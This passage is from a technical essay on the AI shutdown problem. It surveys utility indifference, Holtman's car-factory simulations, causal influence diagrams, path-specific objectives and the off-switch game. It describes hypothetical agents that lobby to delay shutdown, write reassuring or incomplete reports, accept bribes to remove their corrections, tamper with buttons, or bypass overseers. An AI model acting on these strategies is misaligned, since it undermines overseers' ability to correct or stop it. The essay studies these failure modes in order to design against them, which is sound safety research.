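The timing of the compensation matters as well as its size. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies agents that learn what to value from a human's recommendations. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to serve a human whose values it has to infer. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the agent's reward function. The agent can take a safe path, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. An agent with the flipped sign takes the risky path whatever the human recommends, because it counts the −50 outcome as a large gain.

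Suppose the risky path leads through a "button state", where the human can order a shutdown and the agent's code forces it to comply. The human can then recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 to the human on average, since the working agent earns 1 and the faulty one does no harm. But if the agent finds a way around the button state, it takes that route, and the human is worse off on average than with no agent.

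Carey then compensates the agent for shutting down, using what he calls a very naive version of utility indifference. If it shuts down in the button state, it gets whatever it would expect to get by continuing from there. This makes it indifferent to shutting down once it is in that state, but it decides beforehand whether to go there. It goes through the button state and lets the human stop it if a detour would leave it slightly worse off, but takes the detour if that brings even a small benefit. Carey considers a small benefit as realistic as a small loss, because the agent might find another use for the physical or computational resources that the button takes up.

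In an office, the button state might be a weekly review at which the overseer reads a report and may ask the agent to stop. If the agent can finish slightly more work by getting the review postponed, this compensation does not discourage it from asking for the delay. The agent might ask politely and give a true reason.

A better version gives the agent the value it would have expected from avoiding shutdown altogether. Carey objects that an agent that is always indifferent often has no preferred action, so the design doesn't determine what it does. The designer could have the agent defer to the human in a tie, but the agent would be in a tie wherever it could shut down. It would therefore defer in every button state, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved. Messages make it more pressing, since sending one can take no effort. If a reassuring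 report and an accurate one take the same effort and serve the normal goal equally well, the agent has no reason to prefer the accurate one.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong extended indifference to agents that learn over many decisions. A robot that people often interrupt in one part of a building may learn to avoid that area, as if the interruptions were part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility to rule this out. They proved that some standard learning methods already have the property, including Q-learning, which values each action by assuming the agent will act as well as it can afterwards. Others need only small changes. A safely interruptible agent should not, in the long run, learn to write blander reports just because people interrupted it after candid ones.

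### The car factory

The 2015 model allows the agent a single action before the overseer decides. Holtman built a simulation in which the agent acts many times and can spend resources on the decision at each step. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and in each step it chooses one of five actions:

- build 10 petrol cars;
- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press of the button;
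- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press;
- build 10 electric cars;
- do nothing.

The people in this world prefer petrol cars at first because they are cheaper. They gradually discover the disadvantages and, after much deliberation, press a button to signal that petrol-car production should stop. If the agent does nothing to influence them, they press it at the end of step 6. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds before the press, −2 for each one it builds after, and 1 for each electric car at any time. Holtman suggests reading the press as a new law against the sale of petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins.

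The agent predicts the future of its small world perfectly, without having to learn anything, and picks the best course of action, with each step's rewards worth 0.9 times those of the step before. Its behaviour therefore shows where the incentives lead when the agent makes no mistakes. Holtman also sets its lobbying power, the number of steps by which one act of lobbying moves the button press. This number stands for the agent's intelligence, any loopholes in rules against lobbying, and the ability of people and institutions to resist.

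The agent gets 20 per step for making petrol cars before the button is pressed and 10 per step for making electric cars afterwards. Ignoring discounting, it therefore gains 10 for each step of delay. Each act of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car, which loses it 2.

With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that. At every higher power that Holtman tried, from 0.1 to 5, it lobbied to delay the button press. Even at 0.1, lobbying once gave it an extra step, because the simulation moves in whole steps. At 0.6, the agent lobbied in almost every step until people pressed the button. At 5, it needed to lobby only about once in five steps, and people never pressed the button. In the runs where they did press it, the agent switched to electric cars at once, so it would have passed a test of whether it obeyed the button.

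Holtman then tried to remove the incentive by hand. He kept the power at 0.6 and changed the reward for an electric car after the press. At rewards of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the agent still lobbied for delay. At 2, it stopped lobbying. At 2.5, 3 and 3.5, it lobbied for an earlier press. The incentives balance at 2 because a step of production is then worth 20 both before and after the press. Values very close to 2 would presumably have worked too, since the agent gives up a car to lobby. By a rough calculation without discounting, a one-step delay no longer makes up for that car once the electric reward passes 1.8.

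The designer also has to get this value right before starting the agent. Holtman points out that if people waited until the button press to choose it, the agent could lobby them about it.

### A payment computed at the press

Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the idea that solves this problem, which is to have the agent compute the balance itself at the moment of the press. His correction function is

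f = (value of going on from here by the old rewards, as if nobody had pressed) − (value of going on from here by the new rewards).

The agent receives this payment once, just after the press. When the people press at the end of step 6, 19 steps remain. Petrol production over those steps would have been worth about 173 after discounting, and electric production is worth half that. The payment makes up the difference of about 86.5, so the agent's total is the same as if nobody had pressed the button. The total would also be the same if they had pressed a step earlier or later, so the timing doesn't matter to the agent. Holtman ran the corrected agent at powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each time, it built petrol cars for six steps, never lobbied, and switched to electric cars after the press. He also proved that the corrected agent acts on its old rewards before the press and on its new ones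 afterwards. One condition of the proof is that nothing in the agent's world corrupts its reward function.

This function is much like the one from 2015, but it computes the payment as of a different moment. Soares and colleagues compute it as of the agent's last action before the press, looking ahead to cases with and without a press. Holtman computes it from the state of the world when the press happens, so the payment takes into account whatever has already led the overseer to press.

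In the project example, suppose again that the agent has persuaded the overseer to press exactly when the project fails. When the press comes, carrying on would be worth 0 to the agent under its old goal, so the payment makes stopping worth 0 too. The agent gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 5. It would also average 5 without persuasion, so it won't give up anything to persuade the overseer. Armstrong's original 2010 method had the same feature, because it compared only futures with the same history up to the event.

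Holtman tested this with a gamble that the agent could take at step 3. If it won, it built 20 cars in that step. If it lost, it built none, and a small arm pressed the stop button. He tried chances of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. With a version of the 2015 correction, the agent always took the gamble, even at 0.3, where it could expect 6 cars instead of the usual 10. With Holtman's correction, the agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5, and gambled at 0.6 and 0.7, as it would if it considered only the expected number of cars. The arm came with the gamble and took no extra resources to build, and its presence didn't change the corrected agent's choices. Holtman accepts that this breaks the requirement not to cause a press. He proposes making sure that building the arm takes resources and that the agent can take the same gamble without it.

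Holtman also tested the 2015 formula on lobbying and ran into the division by zero that Armstrong had foreseen. The formula needs the value of the cases in which nobody presses the button, but the simulated agent often predicts a press with certainty. When Holtman had the simulator replace the undefined values with zero, the agent went back to lobbying for delay. He then removed the conditions about pressing from the formula to avoid dividing by zero, but still computed the payment from one step before the press. This agent lobbied for an earlier press when its power was 1 or more. The last action before the press produced 9 petrol cars, which count as 18 by the old rewards and −18 by the new ones. The difference gave the agent an accidental bonus of 36, and because of discounting, the bonus was worth more the earlier it came.

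### What the correction leaves open

Holtman's correction cancels the value of the button press itself, but the agent may have other reasons to influence whether the button is pressed. He gave the agent actions that pressed or disabled the button, and let these actions change how many cars the factory produced in that step. The agent left the button alone when these actions cut production by 1 per cent, was indifferent when they did not change production, and pressed or disabled the button when they raised production by 1 per cent.

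His remedy is to build the button so that interfering with it takes substantial resources. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent's core would treat a gap in the messages as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre. However, neither measure makes it harder to persuade the people at the centre to keep sending the messages.

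Persuasion can also have side benefits. A flattering progress report might win the factory a bigger budget as well as make a button press less likely, and the correction would not stop the agent from writing the report to get the budget. Holtman reports a case from his other work, involving "lobbying for other reasons", in which an agent meets every requirement and still falls short.

Outsiders can also bribe the agent to undo the correction. In one version of the simulation, a visitor appears just before step 3 and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction function from its own reward function. The agent refuses offers of up to 4 cars and accepts 6. Its successor, which no longer has the correction, then lobbies to postpone the press. A small bribe is enough because the corrected agent doesn't mind when the press comes and, by its own standard, seems to lose only the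 few cars that its successor will spend on lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe needed rose to 5,006 cars. But with a large penalty, the agent may spend heavily on protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as giant meteorites, and somebody who threatens to alter the function can extort cars from it even if the threat isn't very credible. Holtman concludes that no design can be corrigible in every possible world.

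The corrected agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it interrupted production in step 6 to build a better petrol line, but the people pressed the button before it could use the line. In another run, a physical process was going to destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one car fewer, but it didn't. Soares and colleagues had predicted this neglect. Holtman's solution is a large penalty whenever an agent working by the new rewards could no longer achieve a minimum result. With the penalty, the agent protected its electric production, and in a related test it chose a second assembly line that would obey a stop signal over an equally expensive one that wouldn't.

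He disagrees with Soares and colleagues about how far the neglect extends. Their model places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, and he argues that this partly explains why their agent shows no interest in preserving its shutdown behaviour. In his model, the reward function is part of the world and the agent can alter it, but the agent protects the part that governs its behaviour after a press, as long as a press has some chance of happening. If it altered that part, it would perform worse after the press, while the payment would still subtract what the unaltered agent would have earned.

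The subtraction gives the agent another way to raise its payment, which Holtman found while trying to complete his proof. The formula subtracts an estimate of what an agent with only the new rewards would earn from the same state, and the real agent can lower that estimate. It builds a device that detects an agent with only the new rewards and sabotages its electric-car production. The device does nothing in the real factory, because the agent there still has its full reward function. It acts only in the factory imagined in the calculation, where it lowers the subtracted value. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the larger payment sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage, and he prevents it with a revised formula in which the device cannot tell the real agent from the imagined one. Another online article, also called *utility indifference*, reports that Yudkowsky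 and Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, found a flaw in a similar formula. The article concludes that designers should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

### People as part of the physics

Holtman's model treats everything outside the agent's choice as a physical process. One function gives the probability of each next state of the world, and it covers falling apples, the weather, and people with their emotions and institutions. He notes that the model doesn't assume the agent will see any logical difference between a mechanical actuator it operates by digital commands and a human it controls by messages over the Internet. His proofs therefore apply to persuasion as much as to tampering. If a message would change when the button is pressed, the correction removes whatever the agent would have gained from the change, so the designer doesn't have to define manipulation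 or list its forms.

For the same reason, the model explains little about how persuasion works. Lobbying power, like d in the basic calculation, is a number fixed in advance that doesn't depend on what the people know about the agent's reasons for lobbying.

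## Causal diagrams that show the incentive and objectives that remove it

Holtman found the incentive to lobby by choosing a value for every parameter in his factory model and running the simulation. A causal influence diagram can show that such an incentive is possible without these values. It is a graph whose nodes represent the agent's decisions, chance events and utilities. Arrows into chance events and utilities represent causes, and arrows into decisions represent information the agent has when it decides.

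### The chatbot in numbers

In Carey and Everitt's diagram for their chatbot, arrows run from its first decision (whether to manipulate the human) to the human's request, then to its second decision (whether to keep talking), then to whether the chatbot stops, and finally to the human's utility.

Another node stands for the human's values. The human is equally likely to be better off continuing the conversation or ending it, and the chatbot can't observe which. The human gets 1 from continuing a good conversation, −1 from continuing a bad one, and 0 if the chatbot stops. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate them, they ask it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. Manipulation reverses this, so they ask it to stop exactly when the conversation is good for them.

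A chatbot that leaves the human alone and obeys gives them a utility of 1 in half of conversations and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5. If it manipulates them and then obeys, it ends the good conversations and continues the bad ones, and the average is −0.5. If it manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask, the two reversals cancel out and the average returns to 0.5, although the human no longer controls the chatbot in any useful sense.

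Carey and Everitt also use the notation do(X = x), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, to mean that something outside the model sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. This is different from learning that X equals x. If a chatbot that hasn't manipulated anyone hears a request to stop, it can conclude that the conversation is bad for the human. If an outside force sets the request, the conversation is still as likely to be good as bad, because the human's values didn't affect the request. The chatbot's first decision didn't affect it either.

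### When an agent has an incentive to control the request

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive by changing one variable while the agent keeps following an optimal policy. The variable is given the value it would have had if the agent had acted differently. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the variable if, for every optimal policy, some such replacement changes the agent's expected utility.

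The agent that gets 10 for running on and 2 for stopping does best by sending the reassuring message, which lowers the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.3 and gives the agent an expected payoff of 7.6, ignoring any cost. If the agent still sent the message but the overseer decided as they would have after a neutral one, the agent would expect only 6. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

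Everitt and colleagues also prove a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the utility, so the replacement makes no difference. If there is such a path, the proof shows how to choose numbers for the diagram that produce an incentive.

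The shutdown request lies on such a path whenever the agent's act can affect the request, the request can affect whether the agent keeps running, and the agent's utility depends on whether it keeps running. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce it, so a particular model with that diagram may not have the incentive.

Suppose that the chatbot gets a utility of 1 for continuing to talk and 0 for stopping, and that it always obeys the human's request. Manipulation reverses the request, but half of the requests are to stop either way. The chatbot's expected utility is therefore 0.5 whether or not it manipulates the human, and it has no instrumental control incentive on the request. If instead a manipulated human never asks it to stop, the expected utility of manipulating rises to 1 and the incentive appears, although every arrow in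 the diagram is the same.

If the diagram's arrows are correct, a missing path guarantees that the incentive is absent. A path shows only that the incentive may exist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives, and they note that causal relationships that change over time are difficult to represent in these diagrams.

Another limit of the test is that it covers diagrams with one decision, and the shutdown problem has two. The usual remedy is to fix the agent's later behaviour in advance and treat it as a chance event. The result then depends on the behaviour the designer fixes, because the path from the request to the agent's utility exists only if the agent will obey. This matches the earlier calculation for obedient and disobedient agents.

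An instrumental control incentive is also a fact about the best policies in a model, and it doesn't establish why a particular agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentive from intention. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns whether an optimal agent's utility would change if it controlled the variable. The same test on the diagram applies to both concepts.

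### Threats, lies and true reports

The arrow from the agent's act to the request means only that the act can affect the request, so a threat, a lie and an accurate test result all give the same arrow.

A more detailed diagram can separate some kinds of influence on the overseer. Suppose the designer adds one node for the overseer's circumstances and another for the overseer's beliefs. An agent that makes itself indispensable or prepares to carry out a threat acts through the circumstances, while influence by words alone runs only through the beliefs. But the diagram can't separate a lie from a true report, because both run from the message to the beliefs to the request. They differ in how the message depends on the facts the agent has observed, and an arrow shows only that some dependence exists. An agent that always reports a test result correctly therefore has the same diagram as one that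 always reports the opposite.

An agent with good aims can also have an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the obedient chatbot maximises the human's utility instead of talking time. It gets 0.5 if it leaves the human alone and −0.5 if it manipulates them, so its utility depends on the request and it has the incentive. Here the incentive leads it to keep the request accurate. "Control" in the technical sense includes protecting someone's judgment as well as distorting it.

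In Carey and Everitt's diagram, the shutdown request is a chance event because they study the agent's side of the problem. Their model lets the human respond in any way to what they see, but the designer has to fix that response in advance, as in Holtman's factory. An overseer who discounts the agent's reassurance therefore appears in the model only if the designer specifies that discount.

### Causal indifference

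A designer can remove a path by changing what the agent's utility depends on. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The user's opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make those opinions more extreme if that makes the user's clicks easier to predict. If the designers instead rewarded the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

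Causal indifference does the same for the shutdown request. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) explains it with a three-sided die that the agent never sees. Very rarely, the die triggers a hidden mechanism that stops the button from going down. Equally rarely, it triggers one that presses the button. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, with its normal utility if the mechanism blocked the button and its shutdown utility if the mechanism pressed it. In both cases nobody can affect whether the button goes down, so the agent has no reason to press it or stop anyone else from pressing it. The agent can't see which case it is in, so it behaves the same way when the button works normally.

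Apart from a constant factor for how rare these cases are, the agent maximises

q × E[normal utility | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[shutdown utility | do(press)],

where E stands for the expected value and the designer chooses q, a number between 0 and 1. With q at 0.5, the agent that gets 10 for running on and 2 for stopping has a score of 6 whether or not it sends its reassuring message.

In the project example, the 2015 correction term let the agent raise its value from 5 to 10 by persuading the overseer to press after every failure. Under do(no press), the average still includes the failures, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 whether or not the agent persuades the overseer.

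The agent also prepares for both decisions, which the 2015 agent didn't do. In the construction machinery example, leaving out the stop function raised normal utility by 0.1 and made a later shutdown worse by 1,000. With q at 0.5, the causally indifferent agent would gain 0.05 and lose 500 by leaving it out, so it builds the stop function. Carey and Everitt find that such an agent refrains from building sub-agents that won't shut down. Taylor expects it to gather resources before the button might be pressed, and to postpone important decisions until it has seen the result.

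Fixing the weights also makes the agent ignore signs that a request is coming. If people start sending each other worried emails about the agent, a request becomes more likely, but q stays the same, so the agent won't wind down its work early, even if that would reduce the damage.

Taylor identified two further problems. First, the agent acts as though the button has nothing to do with what people want, so it will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. Second, people whose button fails will try something else, such as bombs. Half of the agent's objective concerns the cases in which the button fails, and in those cases it does better if nobody attacks it. This gives the agent a reason to prevent the attack, which Taylor suggests it might do through psychological manipulation.

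This brings back much of the incentive that causal indifference was supposed to remove. Suppose that when the button is stuck, the agent gets a normal utility of 10 if nobody tries to press it and 2 if somebody tries, fails and then stops the agent by force. If the chance that somebody tries is 0.5, the agent's expected normal utility is 6. A reassuring message that lowers this chance to 0.3 raises the expected utility to 7.6. With q at 0.5, the message is worth 0.8, half of what it was worth to an ordinary agent. The agent has to send the message before it knows whether the button will work, so the overseer also receives it when the button works.

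The problem comes from where the designer cuts the diagram. Setting the button from outside breaks the link between the overseer's hand and the button, but the overseer's wish to stop the agent still affects everything else the overseer does. Telling people not to use force if the button fails would remove the problem in theory, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. A later note, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, argues that the agent should be indifferent between worlds in which people choose differently, rather than between a successful attempt to change its goals and a failed one. The note warns that the simple way of doing this allows "infinite improbability drives", presumably a form of the trick in the project example, in which the agent ties people's choice to its own bad luck.

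### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the idea of blocking a path into a general method. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily do harm through it. Examples include people's preferences and political beliefs. An overseer's judgment about whether to stop an agent fits this description well, since nobody can write down in advance which decision is right.

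The agent evaluates each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate part of the world developed as it would have under a default action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

They do this by cutting the arrows that run to the delicate part from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world, at the current step and every later one. Cutting only the arrows from the agent's actions would leave an indirect path. For example, an agent that was not rewarded for persuading the overseer in a message could still gain by editing the records that the overseer reads.

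Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case, in which the designer blocks the path from the agent's first decision to the request. Causal indifference replaces the request with fixed weights on a request and on no request. A path-specific objective instead uses the decision that the overseer would have made after the default action, which can still depend on the facts. For example, if the project has failed and the overseer would have stopped the agent after a default report, the agent plans for a stop.

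Using the default also affects how the agent treats accidents. Suppose a shortcut would cause visible damage and lead the overseer to stop the agent. The agent's objective counts the overseer's decision as it would have been without the shortcut, so the agent gains nothing from hiding the damage. But the prospect of being stopped doesn't deter it from causing the damage either.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent without the incentive may still systematically change the delicate part of the world as a side effect of pursuing something else. Suppose an agent earns a small bonus for short reports, and the shorter reports leave out doubts that would have led the overseer to stop it. The agent gains nothing from the drop in requests to stop, because its objective uses the requests that would have followed a default report. It still writes short reports for the bonus, and the overseer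 hears fewer reasons to stop it.

Carey and Everitt construct a case in which causal indifference does not prevent manipulation. The agent gets a small reward for manipulating the human, whatever the human then requests. A manipulated human sometimes fails to request shutdown when they would have wanted it, and each failure gives them a utility of −4. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the human to get the reward, then obeys whatever request they make. The human's average utility is −0.25, no better than if the agent had shut down. Utility indifference leads to the same result.

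Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires the delicate part of the world to be robust to actions that don't aim to change it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences push them in many directions. They note that researchers can show a system is unstable by finding an ordinary action that does harm, but proving stability is an open problem.

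An overseer's decision about one agent is probably less stable than a political belief. People hear about politics from many sources, but an overseer may learn about the agent's work almost entirely from the agent. If the agent's reports are slightly incomplete for harmless reasons, little else will correct the overseer's impression. Independent records and other people's reports would make the decision more stable, so a path-specific objective would protect it better.

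The designer also has to know what the overseer would have decided after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects more than a single step ahead, so the method needs a causal model. For shutdown, this would be a model of how the overseer would have responded to a report they never received. The choice of default also matters, because if the default is to say nothing, the agent compares each report with a world in which the overseer knows very little and treats that overseer's decision as the natural one.

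### Two subagents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell use the do-operator differently in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. They keep the two steps of the 2015 model, with a possible button press between them, but build the agent from two subagents that negotiate. One pursues the normal goal and acts as though an outside force will keep the button from being pressed. The other pursues shutdown and acts as though an outside force will press it. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action such as doing nothing.

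Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to make a deal. The normal subagent agrees to let the shutdown subagent control the agent after a press, since it acts as though there won't be one. The shutdown subagent agrees to give up control if nobody presses, since it acts as though someone will. After the overseer decides, the agent therefore fully pursues whichever goal the decision calls for.

The vetoes protect shutdown in the meantime. The shutdown subagent would probably block any plan to build a successor that pursues only the normal goal, because it expects such a successor to do badly once the button is pressed. Neither subagent has a reason to falsify the button's signal, because each acts as though an accurate signal will favour it. Both also treat the button as beyond anyone's influence, so they see no gain in using it to escape bad luck the way the 2015 agent did in the project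 example.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the agent won't try to influence the button. They worry that betting with outside agents that have ordinary beliefs about the button might give it an incentive to do so. A commenter on the proposal adds that the agent would bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a human pushes it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better.

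Such a bet could lead to influence on the overseer, as in the following example. Suppose there is an even chance that the overseer will try to press the button, and an outsider proposes a bet that applies only if the button stays up. The agent receives 11 if the overseer tried to press it and pays 10 if not. The normal subagent acts as though the button will stay up in either case, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 and accepts. The shutdown subagent acts as though the button will go down, so it expects no payment and has no reason to object. In reality, a working button stays up only if nobody tries to press it, so the agent pays 10 every time the bet applies.

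After accepting the bet, the normal subagent also does better if the overseer tries to press the button. A message that raises the chance of an attempt from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the bet's expected value from 0.5 to 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.7. The agent would therefore try to persuade the overseer to press the button, and if it succeeded, the button would go down even though neither subagent meant to change its state.

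A reply to the proposal suggests adding a third subagent with realistic beliefs, which would trade with the other two and so correct the odds at which the whole agent bets. The reply does not settle whether this subagent would give the agent a reason to influence the button.

The proposal has drawbacks even without outside bets. Because the shutdown subagent can veto everything, it must be able to do better than the default, or it will block all useful work. Wentworth and Lorell also don't try to make the agent maintain the button or look after the people who operate it. Another commenter points out that both subagents care a great deal about reading the button correctly but not at all about whether people can reach it. A person could cut the wires or block the camera, so the subagents might prefer to keep the button in a vault full of sensors, with no humans inside.

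### No reason to inform the overseer

Cutting the path to the request also removes the agent's reason to tell the overseer what they need to know. Carey and Everitt list this as a failure of causal indifference. A warning about a fault helps the overseer mainly by leading them to stop the agent, so its benefit runs from the message, through the overseer's beliefs and request, to their utility. Causal indifference treats the request as set from outside, so it counts none of this benefit.

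As under utility indifference, the agent therefore gives no warning if doing so takes effort that its normal goal doesn't reward. Even if that goal included avoiding the harm from the fault, the agent would have no reason to warn anyone unless the warning led people to do something useful other than stopping the agent.

The chatbot that maximised the human's utility had an instrumental control incentive to keep the request accurate. An objective that removes every such incentive on the request removes this honest kind along with the manipulative kind. This is why the proof that causal indifference keeps the human in control needs a separate assumption about the human's judgment. Carey and Everitt assume that the resulting agent ensures vigilance, meaning that the human asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better given the information they have. They call this a bridging assumption,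 and it fails in their case of the agent that manipulates for a small reward.

A designer could add a separate reward for informing the overseer, and Carey and Everitt mention training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. If that reward depended on how well informed the overseer felt, a path would run from the report through the overseer's beliefs to the agent's utility, and the diagram would again admit an incentive to shape those beliefs. Basing the reward on a comparison between the report and records that the agent can't alter would remove that path, but the reward would then cover only recorded facts.

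## The off-switch game and when deferring to the human pays

Causal indifference leaves the agent with no reason to keep the overseer informed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that benefits from the overseer's decision. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human values, and it can learn about those values from how the human responds to a proposal.

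### The value of waiting

The agent is considering an act that would be worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability for each possible value. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. The human then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

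A rational human allows the act if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the agent off. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)],

while acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative. Waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. This is the main theorem of the off-switch game.

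Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the act whenever it would do harm. Waiting is still better when the agent is 99 per cent confident that the act is good, since acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

The result depends on the human's choice being linked to U. If lightning strikes determined whether the agent was switched off, and left it running with probability 0.6, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that treats the human as such a random event never strictly prefers to wait. Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request is evidence of danger relies on the same link.

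An agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent serving customers with varied preferences, each of whom gave it a noisy signal of what they wanted. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. The loss from excess uncertainty was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

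### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when e is 0.4. Above that, the agent does better by bypassing the human.

The threshold depends on the agent's confidence. If the agent thinks the act is good with probability q, where q is above a half, waiting is worth 10q − 10e and acting is worth 20q − 10. It therefore defers as long as e, the chance that the human misjudges the act, is less than 1 − q, the chance that the act is harmful. An agent that is 99 per cent confident does not defer to a human who errs in more than one decision in a hundred.

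Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. This human allows the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. In the example, a β of 10 gives an error rate of about 0.27, and a β of 25 gives about 0.4, where deference ends. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

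σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is the loss those overrides would cause if they were random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do, and the toddler's decisions would hardly depend on whether something was wrong, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

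*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and this particular kind of error. Because the human has only two choices, any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of making the worse one. The paper shows that the agent's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of those cases. The agent prefers acting to waiting when the expected benefit lost to unnecessary stops is greater than the expected harm prevented by justified ones.

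An agent that is inclined to act will therefore tolerate a lax overseer sooner than an overcautious one. If the overseer never stops a good act but misses 90 per cent of the bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4, and the agent still defers. If the overseer catches every bad act but also stops 70 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the agent bypasses the overseer. This preference would reverse if the agent thought the act was probably bad, because it would then be comparing waiting with switching itself off.

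### Adding a message to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the game to stand in for more complicated situations, including ones with communication and deception. But the agent has no move that changes the human's choice. It can let the human choose, or prevent the choice by acting or switching itself off. The theorem shows when an agent would rather ask than go ahead without asking, but not what the agent would tell the human if its words could change the answer.

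Suppose the agent can send a message before it waits, and the message changes the human's error rate e. Since waiting is worth 6 − 10e, a message that lowers e from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth 2 to the agent, and one that raises e by confusing the human makes the agent worse off. This agent therefore has a reason to explain its plan and report its faults.

However, an agent that shares the human's goal can still have an incentive to make a shutdown request less likely. Suppose the human stops 30 per cent of good acts and allows 10 per cent of bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.8. Without knowing whether the act is good, the agent sends a reassuring message that leads the human to stop no good acts but allow 40 per cent of bad ones. This raises the value of waiting to 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 and lowers the probability of a stop from 0.54 to 0.24. The human also gains on average if the agent's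 probabilities are right, but has not agreed to allow four times as many bad acts.

If the agent's probabilities are wrong, its interests and the human's diverge. Suppose the act is still good with probability 0.6, but the agent puts this at 0.99, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that waiting is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so it will bypass the human if it can. If designers remove its ability to disable the switch, it can still get 9.8 by persuading the human to allow the act in every case. The agent expects this persuasion to raise the value of waiting by 0.4, but it actually lowers it from 5.5 to 2.

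An agent with the flipped sign in Carey's example would have a stronger incentive to influence the human. It counts −10 as a gain and +10 as a loss, so the choices of a human who never errs are worth −6 to it. If it could persuade the human to reverse every choice, it would get 4, and the human would get −4 instead of 6.

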